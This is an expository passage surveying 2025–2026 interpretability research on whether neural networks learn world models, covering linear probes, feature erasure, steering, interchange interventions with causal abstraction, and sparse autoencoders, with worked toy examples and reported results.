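In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and argue that fine-tuning destroyed the information it was meant to reveal. They used 50 test sets outside the training range to compare several ways of predicting the force.

| Method | Correlation with true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 |
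| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning only the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning weakened the network's representations of speed and distance but not its representation of mass. Internò and colleagues attribute the weakening to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to represent more than it does. On a simulated supernova that the networks predicted poorly, a linear probe for internal energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2, while fine-tuning the whole network reached 0.71, presumably because the network learned the quantity from scratch. These are good reasons not to use fine-tuning to measure what a network already represents. They don't refute Vafa and colleagues' claim about new tasks, because if ordinary fine-tuning discards the force, the network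 isn't using it to learn the new task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the original training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token with a random initial vector. The network never fully learned which bins were neighbours. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained vectors with an R² of only 0.86, too low for computing distances reliably. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the network received. The table gives the approximate R² of their linear probes.

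| Positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

A short calculation explains the difference. If the time step Δt is small, the next position is approximately

2r_t − r_(t−1) + a(Δt)²

where r_t is the current position and a is the acceleration. A network that sees only two positions has to compute a, since the other terms are a weighted sum of its input. One that sees 100 positions can work out the ellipse and continue along it, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. The networks with the longer history also made more accurate predictions, so predicting orbits well doesn't require an exact representation of force.

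The table also suggests that an R² of 0.9 for force is weak evidence, because networks that represented the ellipse much more precisely also reached it. Internò and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, although their test sets were harder.

Sometimes the data fit more than one law equally well. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare an attraction that falls with the square of the distance with one that grows in proportion to the distance. If both equal 1 at distance 1, an object that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 follows the same circle under either law. Releasing the object from rest at distance 2 distinguishes the laws, because its acceleration is then 1/4 under the first and 2 under the second. The simulated solar systems contained orbits of many shapes, so this ambiguity does not explain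 the failure there.

### What counts as a learned world model

Whether the results on beliefs and orbits conflict depends on what "world model" means. According to the definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a network contains a world model if a simple function of its activations, such as a weighted sum, gives a simple description of the world behind the input. Further terms help to exclude trivial cases:

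- A world model is **learned** if no equally simple function of the raw input gives the same description.
- It is **emergent** if no simple function of the network's output gives it.
- It is **causal** if it determines some aspect of the output, which researchers can test by changing it.
- It is **local** if all this holds only for some inputs.

The belief states in Mess3 are probably learned, because they are non-linear in the tokens and the regression improved during training. They are not emergent, because a weighted sum of the next-token probabilities recovers them. The belief states in the XOR process are emergent. Neither experiment tested whether its belief states are causal.

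Force also counts as learned in the unchanged orbit network, because the probe scores much lower on the raw input. It is less clear that force is emergent in the networks that see two positions. By the formula above, acceleration is approximately a weighted sum of the two visible positions and the predicted one, so a successful probe for its components is not very surprising. A successful probe for the magnitude of the force is better evidence, because the magnitude is not a weighted sum of the components.

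This definition concerns only the representation of states. It doesn't require a network to represent the law that connects them, or to use them in new tasks, which is what the inductive bias probe tests. An orbit network can therefore contain a learned world model in this sense and still fail that probe.

### Physics in video models

Video generators are much larger and were not trained specifically to get physics right. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, studied three that work by removing noise from a compressed video. They rendered scenes with a physics simulator, added noise, and trained linear probes on the generators' activations and on the noisy input. With the most noise, probes on the input were at chance, but probes on the activations could recover a rolling ball's speed and direction. With less noise, probes on the input could recover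 them too. For gravity, probes on the activations kept an advantage of at least 0.40 in R² even at the lowest noise level. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) describes a more direct comparison, called conditional probing, which measures how much a probe improves when it receives the activations in addition to the input.

A single frame does not reveal gravity, because gravity is an acceleration. But probes predicted gravity from activations at a single time point with an R² between 0.41 and 0.81, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 from the noise-free compressed video at that point. The generators therefore combine information from several frames and store the result in the activations at individual time points. Probes were most accurate on the 1–2% of tokens around the object.

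Kneifl and colleagues showed a causal effect only for rolling direction. Pushing activations along the probe's direction for "right" made some balls roll right that would have rolled left, and it worked more often than asking for this in the prompt. Pushing towards "left" made none of them roll right. Similar edits for other quantities did not work. Rolling direction is visible in the finished video. Gravity is a better candidate for an emergent feature, but there is no such causal evidence for it.

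V-JEPA 2 is a model that encodes videos but does not generate them. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, found little sign that it computes a quantity such as direction once and reuses it wherever needed, as a physics engine would. About a third of the way through the network, the accuracy of linear probes at distinguishing physically possible from impossible videos rose from near chance to 85–95%. The direction of motion became decodable at the same depth, but the two features occupied almost perpendicular subspaces.

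According to *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes for this distinction were at chance on the compressed input of video generators, while probes on the generators' activations often did better than probes on dedicated encoders. How models store the distinction may depend on the test. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, linear probes on V-JEPA models scored 43–48%, non-linear probes scored 72–88%, and probes that could compare moments in time scored over 93%. The stronger probes may have done part of the computation themselves.

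The training objective also limits which hidden quantities a video model learns. Some models learn to predict a representation of the next frame instead of its pixels. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that a target computed from a single frame cannot contain velocity, whatever the encoder, because one frame shows where objects are but not how fast they are moving. Representing pose and motion separately fixed this and improved planning.

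## Testing whether the network uses a feature

Much of the evidence about beliefs, forces and video physics comes from probes alone, and a probe can decode a quantity that doesn't affect the output, such as the board in the one-layer Othello network. Researchers can test for use more directly by intervening on a feature: erasing it, shifting it, or replacing its value with the value from another input. All three interventions can give misleading results, and the third has seemed to reveal an algorithm even in networks with random weights.

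### Three grades of evidence

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, define three grades of evidence for a feature, using a linear probe with weights w:

- Weak decodability: the probe predicts the feature on new data from the training distribution.
- Strong decodability: the same probe, without retraining, stays accurate when the experimenter changes the part of the input on which the feature depends.
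- Steerability: moving the activation along w, until the probe reads the value for a changed input, makes the network act as it would on that input.

π0.5 is a network that controls a robot from camera images, readings of the robot's own position and a written instruction. A probe on an early layer predicted task progress, defined as the share of the task's time still remaining, with an R² of 0.95. But the probe's output hardly changed when the instruction was switched from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" while the images still showed a robot moving the pear. The probe had probably relied on the images alone.

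They then trained a probe on a later layer, adding examples with swapped instructions, all labelled as no progress. This probe did respond to the instruction, though its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33. Bhardwaj and colleagues count this as strong decodability, but the evidence is weaker than their definition requires, because the probe had seen swapped instructions in training and may have learned to detect a mismatch between instruction and scene.

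Steering the first layer with a shift of 0.2 did not change the progress that probes decoded from later layers, nor did it make the robot's actions resemble those from a later stage of the task. The network may still use progress, because the shift followed a probe direction from the layer where the earlier probe's output had not depended on the instruction.

### Erasing a direction

To erase a direction w of length 1 from an activation h, an experimenter subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

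h′ = h − (h·w)w

After trying to remove a feature from a network, researchers usually conclude that the network needed the feature if it then does worse at its task, and that it did not if its performance stays the same. Both conclusions assume that the feature was actually removed.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked this assumption by training a new probe on the activations after the erasure. The networks had four layers and came from five architectures, including transformers and recurrent networks. At every position in a sequence, they had to output one of the following:

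- the parity of the bits so far;
- the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of three objects, which has six possible values;
- the current nesting depth in a string of brackets.

Parity and the combined rearrangement are non-linear features of the input. Depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so it is linear apart from a cap at 10.

The new probes were about as accurate as the old ones. For parity in one recurrent network, accuracy was 0.987 before the erasure and 0.988 after it. This can happen if, for example, a layer stores a bit y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Erasing that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y. The network fails if its later layers read the first copy and succeeds if they read the second, but neither result shows whether it needs y.

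Jiang therefore used iterative nullspace projection, an older method that erases the probe's direction, trains a new probe, and erases that direction too. The process repeats until no linear probe does better than chance or the number of erased directions reaches a set limit. For comparison, Jiang erased the same number of random directions. The table gives averages over four runs, with losses as shares of the network's accuracy above chance.

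| Task and network | Chance | New probe's accuracy after erasure | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 (recurrent) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Parity, LSTM (recurrent) | 0.50 | 0.86 | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Rearrangements, transformer | 0.17 | 0.19 | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 0.09 | 0.31 | 93.2% | 58.6% |

The networks had lost at most 4.9% on parity and rearrangements when a single direction was erased, which would have suggested that they hardly used these features. The new results reverse that conclusion for most of the networks. For bracket depth, the procedure removed 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions, which does a lot of damage whichever directions they are. The comparison is clearer with 32 directions, where the transformer lost 83%, against 4% for random directions.

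After the erasure, a new probe could still read parity from the LSTM with 86% accuracy, so by Jiang's own argument the drop in the network's accuracy doesn't show that it needed parity. The drop may only show that the output layer needed parity in a particular form. The same caution applies to two pretrained language models that Jiang fine-tuned on parity, because the erasure was usually incomplete. These models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% when random directions were erased.

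In one run of another recurrent network, the erasure at the last layer brought linear probes for parity down to chance, but the network still solved the task. Because this was the last layer, parity presumably remained there in a non-linear form. No known method removes every non-linear trace of a feature.

A probe can be most accurate at one layer while erasing its direction does more damage at another. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 23 (99.0%). Erasing its direction there lowered the model's accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, while the same procedure at layer 19 lowered it by 46.

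### Shifting along a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction instead of removing it. To change a probe's reading by Δ, the shift is

h′ = h + Δ·w/|w|²

where the division by |w|² makes the reading change by exactly Δ. If the output changes as it would for a real change in the feature, the direction has at least some control over the behaviour.

The best direction for reading a feature may be the wrong one for changing it. Suppose a layer contains (s + e, e), where s is the feature and e is an unrelated quantity. A linear probe for s needs the weights (1, −1) to cancel e. Moving the activation along this direction until the probe's output rises by Δ adds (Δ/2, −Δ/2), which raises s by Δ but also lowers e by Δ/2. Changing s alone by Δ would add (Δ, 0).

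Shifts can also produce activations that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example with activations (a, b, c, d) and three ReLU units:

u1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)

u3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units' activations is positive. To change an input's classification from B to A, the experimenter adds class A's average activations minus class B's, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the input's activations.

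| Input | Activation | u1 | u2 | u3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The shift works in both cases, but in case 1 it works only through u3, which is inactive on every natural input. The experiment would seem to confirm a theory of how the network recognises class A, but it would not show how the network normally does so. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural activations with three common intervention methods in real models. They consider these activations harmless for many purposes if the change has no effect on later layers, but dangerous if it activates units like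 u3.

One safeguard is to measure how far an edit moves the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports edits to the language model Gemma 3 that kept the cosine similarity to the original activations above 0.99. One edit restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence at the main position and none at a neighbouring control position, although the edits moved activations about as far at both. General disruption therefore can't explain the difference. Overall similarity might still miss a change to a single unit like u3 among thousands.

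A stricter test checks whether the network continues correctly from the edited state. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained a recurrent network to simulate two colliding discs. To change a disc's velocity, they shifted the 192-dimensional hidden state once, within a four-dimensional subspace, then ran the network for 12 steps without further input. The simulation followed the intended path. Random shifts and shifts meant for a different target did not have this effect. Edits to position failed these controls.

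Even this success doesn't mean that the network keeps velocity in that subspace. In *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026), the same researchers followed the change through later steps. After one step, at most 13.7% of the change's squared length remained in the original four dimensions, because the network's own dynamics had moved most of it into other dimensions.

### Swapping in a value from another input

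An interchange intervention avoids having to choose the size of a shift. It takes the feature's value from a second input, as in this example from Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*:

1. Run the network on the base input, "The sum of 27 and 64 is", and on the source input, "The sum of 18 and 11 is".
2. Replace the part of the base activation that should store the carry with the same part of the source activation.
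3. Run the remaining layers and read the answer.

The base sum has a carry because 7 + 4 is more than 9, and the source sum has none. If the network computes a carry and the experimenter has found where it is stored, the answer should change from 91 to 81.

Causal abstraction is the theory behind this test. It describes an algorithm as a graph of variables, here the sum of the ones digits, the sum of the tens digits and the carry. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing its variables always has the same effect as making the corresponding changes in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

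A variable rarely corresponds to particular units, so researchers look for an alignment map, an invertible function φ that rewrites the activation in new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. The swap replaces those coordinates and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. Distributed alignment search, a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, keeps the network's weights fixed and learns φ by gradient descent so that swaps produce the algorithm's answers. In the original method φ is a rotation, so the variable must lie in a linear subspace.

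High accuracy would be good evidence that the network uses the feature, since the variable's value would control the output as it does in the algorithm. But swapping can also create unnatural activations. Grant and colleagues point out that if a class's activations fill a circle of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another can give a point as far as 1.41r from the centre. An even bigger problem is that φ is trained using the desired answers.

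### Why an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, almost any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task it solves. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer. (The XOR network, which merges (0,1) and (1,0), violates this condition.)
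- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units and layers for the algorithm's variables, with a unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a map that does the algorithm's work itself. In simplified form, with inputs numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. The map gives each input's activation coordinates that each identify the input. Input 3 becomes (3, 3) and input 7 becomes (7, 7).
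2. The first coordinate stands for the variable. Swapping it from input 7 into input 3 gives (7, 3), which no input produces naturally.
3. The pair (7, 3) is enough to work out the algorithm's answer, with the variable's value taken from input 7 and everything else from input 3.
4. The map's inverse must turn (7, 3) into some activation, and nothing restricts which. The proof chooses one for which the network outputs the algorithm's answer. Infinitely many activations lead to each output, so every mixed pair can have its own, and the map remains invertible.

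If input 3 is "27 and 64" and input 7 is "18 and 11", the inverse can send (7, 3) to any unused activation that makes the network output 81. This works even if the network never computes a carry. A linear map can't be chosen this freely, because its values on enough natural activations determine its values on every mixture of them.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, but gradient descent found maps that worked just as well in experiments. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect object identification task. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA.

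When the map was a reversible neural network, interchange accuracy was 100% for randomly initialized models of every size. These models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last condition. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout the model's training, while a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

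### The non-linear representation dilemma

Unrestricted maps can find features that a network doesn't have, but linear maps may miss features that it stores non-linearly, and some features do seem to lie along curves. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) extends steering to such features by converting the activation to new coordinates with an invertible non-linear function, changing one coordinate, and converting back. The proof relies on the same flexibility that makes these edits possible.

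Limiting the map's complexity is a compromise, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity is too much, and research on probes never settled the same question. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, one- and two-layer maps became sufficient, which suggests that the model had put the variable into a simpler form. Entrants in a 2025 competition to locate variables in language models submitted one fully non-linear map and one that used only a fixed non-linear function, tanh. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that one of the non-linear methods reached 100% interchange accuracy at its best layer on one test, but warns that such maps are highly expressive.

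Testing on new kinds of input is more promising. The perfect scores on random models came from held-out sentences, so an ordinary test set isn't enough. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy was low. A map that had found the model's own variable should work for any names. In artificial classification tasks, Grant and colleagues found that alignments that moved activations further from the natural distribution did worse on new classes. Training the map to keep activations close to that distribution improved the results.

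Such tests can reject a hypothesis, but a failure is hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used rotations to search for the carry in two versions of a language model that added four-digit numbers. On 64 new pairs of problems, swaps gave exactly the right answer in 1.6% of cases for one version and 12.5% for the other. The models may not store a carry at that point, or they may store it non-linearly. The search may also have failed to find it, since accuracy was no better on the pairs used to choose among the learned maps.

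*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests, as further safeguards, giving each variable a separate part of the system and changing several variables at once, which can reveal interactions that single changes miss. According to the paper, these measures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* shows that even linear maps are not safe, which makes the dilemma more serious. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, g and n. The number g is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, and no later layer uses it. The number n controls the verb, which is plural if n is positive. All the subjects are singular, so n is always −1.

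With the linear coordinates u = g and v = n − g, a sentence about a man has u = −1 and v = 0. Swapping in u = 1 from a sentence about a woman gives n = u + v = 1, and the model continues with "are" instead of "is". The model then seems to use the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural, even though its choice doesn't depend on g. This happens because the map has connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs to another that controls the output.

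Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a layer contains two such directions and the inputs form sufficiently tight, well-separated groups along the first. They also found one in Pythia-1B, where a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Critics and defenders of these methods have argued about similar cases since 2024. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can succeed by combining a direction that doesn't affect the output with one that is normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine feature may also lie partly along directions that have no effect later on. The new argument requires only that the two directions be causally unrelated, not that either be inactive. Its weakness is that the paper doesn't define "causally unrelated" exactly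 for a neural network, though knowledge of English is enough to judge the case of gender and verb number.

The carry in Llama-3.1-8B is a harder case, because a model that adds numbers might well compute a carry. Rotations had failed to find it, but the slightly more flexible map did. When Sutter and colleagues plotted the two coordinates, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions coincided for ordinary subject-verb agreement. Sutter and colleagues could also use the carry to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would never do.

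Their remaining evidence is weaker. Erasing the two dimensions reduced the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which suggests the model doesn't need them. But Jiang's results show that a network can store a feature redundantly, so erasing two dimensions might do little harm even if they held a carry that the model uses.

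## Finding features without labels

Probes and interchange interventions test for a quantity that a researcher has already thought of, such as a carry or the owner of a disc. A network may also compute many features that nobody has thought to label. Researchers can find some of them by looking for the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. But one unit often responds to several features, so most recent work uses sparse autoencoders to look for directions in the activations instead of single units.

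### Inputs that activate a unit

The simplest method is to run a large dataset through the network and look at the examples on which a unit is most active. These examples are realistic, but they can mislead. If a unit's top photographs all show dogs on grass, the unit could be responding to the dogs or the grass.

*Feature Visualization* describes how to synthesise an image that strongly activates a unit. The researcher starts from random noise, computes how each pixel affects the unit's activation, and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase it, keeping the network's weights fixed. This helps to separate what causes the unit to activate from what merely tends to be present when it does.

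Without constraints, the resulting image is mostly noise and fine patterns that look meaningless to people, although the unit responds to them strongly. Researchers suppress these patterns by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or by slightly shifting, rotating and scaling the image before each step. They can also restrict the search to images that a generative model can produce. This gives the most realistic images, but it may be unclear whether a detail comes from the unit or the generative model.

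A single synthetic image can also suggest too narrow an interpretation. One unit's image showed eyes and downward curves, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers synthesised several images at once and penalised similarities between them, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. This suggested that the unit responds to the texture of fur. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this, including a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

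### Why single units mislead

This method also revealed the unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. A small example shows how such units can arise. Suppose a layer has two units and stores three features along these directions:

A: (1, 0)

B: (0, 1)

C: (0.6, 0.8)

Unit 1 is active when A or C is present, and unit 2 is active when B or C is present. No unit stands for C alone. C activates unit 1 less strongly than A does and unit 2 less strongly than B does, so A and B would dominate the units' top examples, and a researcher might not notice C.

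A random direction can easily seem meaningful, and there are infinitely many directions, so looking at directions instead of units doesn't solve the problem by itself. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment on the language model BERT, in which annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a unit or direction. They found one in 80% of the sets for single units, 82% of the sets for random directions, and only 14% of random sets of sentences. One unit received three incompatible descriptions when the sentences came from three different collections of text. A convincing set of examples is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a direction, and a search for directions needs some other criterion.

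### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train on activations from one place in the network they are studying. It uses sparsity as the criterion for learning a set of directions, called a dictionary, that can reproduce every activation using only a few directions at a time.

Its encoder turns an activation h into a list of numbers called latents, usually many more than h has dimensions:

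z = ReLU(Wh + b)

Its decoder then adds up one learned direction per latent, each scaled by that latent's value, plus a constant vector c:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, and the rest is a sparsity penalty with strength λ. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but the derivative of that count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. Barez and colleagues explain that the directions usually have a fixed length of 1 because training could otherwise halve every latent and double every direction, which would reduce the penalty without making the latents any sparser.

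For the layer with features A, B and C, an autoencoder with those three directions, c = 0 and the following encoder separates the features:

z_A = ReLU(h₁ − (3/4)h₂)

z_B = ReLU(h₂ − (4/3)h₁)

z_C = ReLU(2.5h₁ + 2.5h₂ − 2.5)

| Feature present | Activation | z_A | z_B | z_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The activation for C also equals 0.6 times direction A plus 0.8 times direction B, so the autoencoder can reconstruct it exactly using either A and B or C alone. Only the sparsity term favors a separate direction for C: if λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.14 with A and B and 0.10 with C.

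The penalty also makes the trained latents slightly too small. Reducing z_C from 1 to 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but lowers the penalty by 0.005, so the total loss falls. Newer variants avoid this. TopK autoencoders have no penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each activation, with k commonly between 32 and 150. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent and leave values above it unchanged.

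Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in a large dictionary may never become active, according to Shi and colleagues. Training inactive latents on whatever the others failed to reconstruct helped reduce the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. In a dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, roughly 12 million were ever active. These figures are not counts of the features in either model, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary and several latents may overlap.

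### What the method assumes

A sparse autoencoder can recover features only if each one has its own direction, the activation is a sum of these directions, and few features are active at once. If these assumptions are wrong, training still returns a dictionary, but its entries may not correspond to the network's features. For example, training tends to spread a curved feature over many latents.

The example above shows why sparsity matters. If A and B are both present, the activation is (1, 1). The correct latents, 1 for A and 1 for B, have a penalty of 2λ. But latents of 0.25 for A and 1.25 for C give the same activation with a penalty of only 1.5λ, so the incorrect latents have a lower loss. This does little harm if A and B rarely occur together.

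The method assumes nothing about how a feature depends on the raw input. In the XOR network, the hidden layer's activations are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). An autoencoder with two latents can reconstruct them exactly by giving each non-zero point its own direction, and no exact reconstruction has a lower penalty. The latent for (1, 0) is then ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂), which is XOR. The autoencoder would thus find a non-linear feature without labels, even though its decoder only computes a weighted sum. In a language model, the activations come after many layers of non-linear processing, so a single direction can represent something as complicated as a security flaw in code.

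### Reconstruction is not recovery

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by the share of the activations' variance that it explains. This share can be high even when the directions it learns are wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common variants, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match in their dictionaries. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting, so recovery can depend heavily on the variant. Researchers can't run this check on a language model because they don't know its true directions.

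Board games offer a partial check on trained networks. Shi and colleagues report a study that measured how well single autoencoder latents from a transformer trained on chess moves matched known properties of the board. The best autoencoders scored 0.48 out of a perfect 1, compared with 0.11 for autoencoders trained on a network with random weights and 0.98 for linear probes. The autoencoders found information the network had learned about the board, but missed much of what the probes could decode.

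Some popular scores hardly depend on the learned directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also compares ordinary autoencoders with versions in which the encoder or the directions stayed at or near their random starting values while everything else was trained on real activations. These versions scored 0.87 on how well short descriptions predict when latents are active, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On how well single latents detect named concepts, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. In a stricter test, researchers edited a few latents in GPT-2 to change which name the model would give as an indirect object. An autoencoder with frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones.

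### Comparison with linear probes

If latents correspond to a network's own features, they should be good inputs for a classifier, especially when labels are scarce or unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tests this under four conditions: few training examples, very unequal class sizes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. Classifiers trained on latents did better than logistic regression on the original activations for some datasets, but did worse on average under all four conditions. Adding the latent-based classifiers to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently help either.

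Other studies have found an advantage for autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, attributes part of the disagreement to the choice of baseline. Some favourable results came from comparisons with a probe that used only the last token's activation. The advantage shrank when ordinary probes could also combine activations from the whole text. The studies differed in other ways too, so the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

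Autoencoders have least to offer when somebody has already named the concepts, as in these comparisons. Sam Marks and co-authors ran an experiment closer to the intended use of autoencoders. They trained a classifier to identify people's professions from the activations of a small language model, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then inspected the 67 latents that most affected the classifier and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced test data, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 24% to 76%. Switching off 55 random latents left it at 24%. The method needed no labels for gender, though the person still had to recognise which latents were irrelevant.

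### Splitting, absorption and dictionary size

A latent in a small dictionary often splits into several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a latent for the word "bank" splits into "investment bank" and "river bank". Splitting may reveal a distinction that the network makes, but it can also lower the loss when there is nothing to distinguish. In one test on data consisting of two round clusters in 100 dimensions, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. A lower loss is therefore not evidence that the additional features exist.

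In absorption, a general latent is inactive on some inputs where it should be active. Suppose the features "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" have perpendicular directions of length 1. If each has its own latent, the word *short* activates both latents, and the penalty is 2λ. If the latent for *short* instead points halfway between the two directions, it alone can reconstruct the activation with a value of √2, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The latent for "starts with S" is then inactive on *short*. Researchers found this case in Gemma-2-2B. Looking only at the general latent's top examples would not reveal the gap, because all of them would start with S.

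Dictionaries that are too small instead merge features that often occur together. No single size is best on every measure. In SAEBench, a benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries, increasing the size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for every variant but made absorption worse for all except one. The exception, the Matryoshka autoencoder, has to reconstruct the activation from each of several nested parts of its dictionary. The smallest part has room only for general features. In one comparison, this design reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered the explained variance by two percentage points.

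The random starting weights also affect the result. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the latents recur when the same autoencoder is retrained, although frequent latents and ones with a clear meaning tend to be stable. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that the unstable latents lie in roughly the same subspaces each time. Sparsity was supposed to pick out individual directions that are otherwise determined only up to a linear transformation, but it apparently fails to do so for many latents.

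### Correlated features

Early toy models of superposition mostly used independent features, for which overlapping directions only cause errors. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlap can be useful when features are correlated, as they are in real text. Suppose two words always occur together and a network stores both in one dimension, each with weight 1/√2. Reading off either word gives 0.5 from the word itself and 0.5 from the other, which adds up to the correct value of 1. Weight decay favours this arrangement because the squared weights total 1, whereas storing the words in separate dimensions would require a total of 2.

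Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia. When the hidden layer was narrow, or when they used weight decay, words with related meanings had similar directions. The months formed a circle in calendar order, because January appears more often with December and February than with August. "December" also helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

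The word "Beatles" shows how much a network can rely on such help. The network could hardly reconstruct the word when it appeared alone. In real passages, it explained more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed false positives. Wider layers had more room for the words, so their directions became closer to perpendicular, though not all at once. The months lost their circular arrangement while Roman numerals were still in order.

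Word lists are far simpler than a language model's activations, but the result makes autoencoders harder to evaluate. If a latent merges "December" and "Christmas", the autoencoder may have failed to separate two features, or it may have accurately captured how the network stores them. The autoencoder's loss doesn't show which is true.

### Standing in 2026 and alternatives

Sparse autoencoders are still widely used. Researchers can download dictionaries for several language model families, including Gemma 3 and, since 2026, Qwen3.5. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses such dictionaries to study how multilingual models settle on a language. Only a few hundred of the tens of thousands of latents are active at a time, so researchers have a manageable number to examine.

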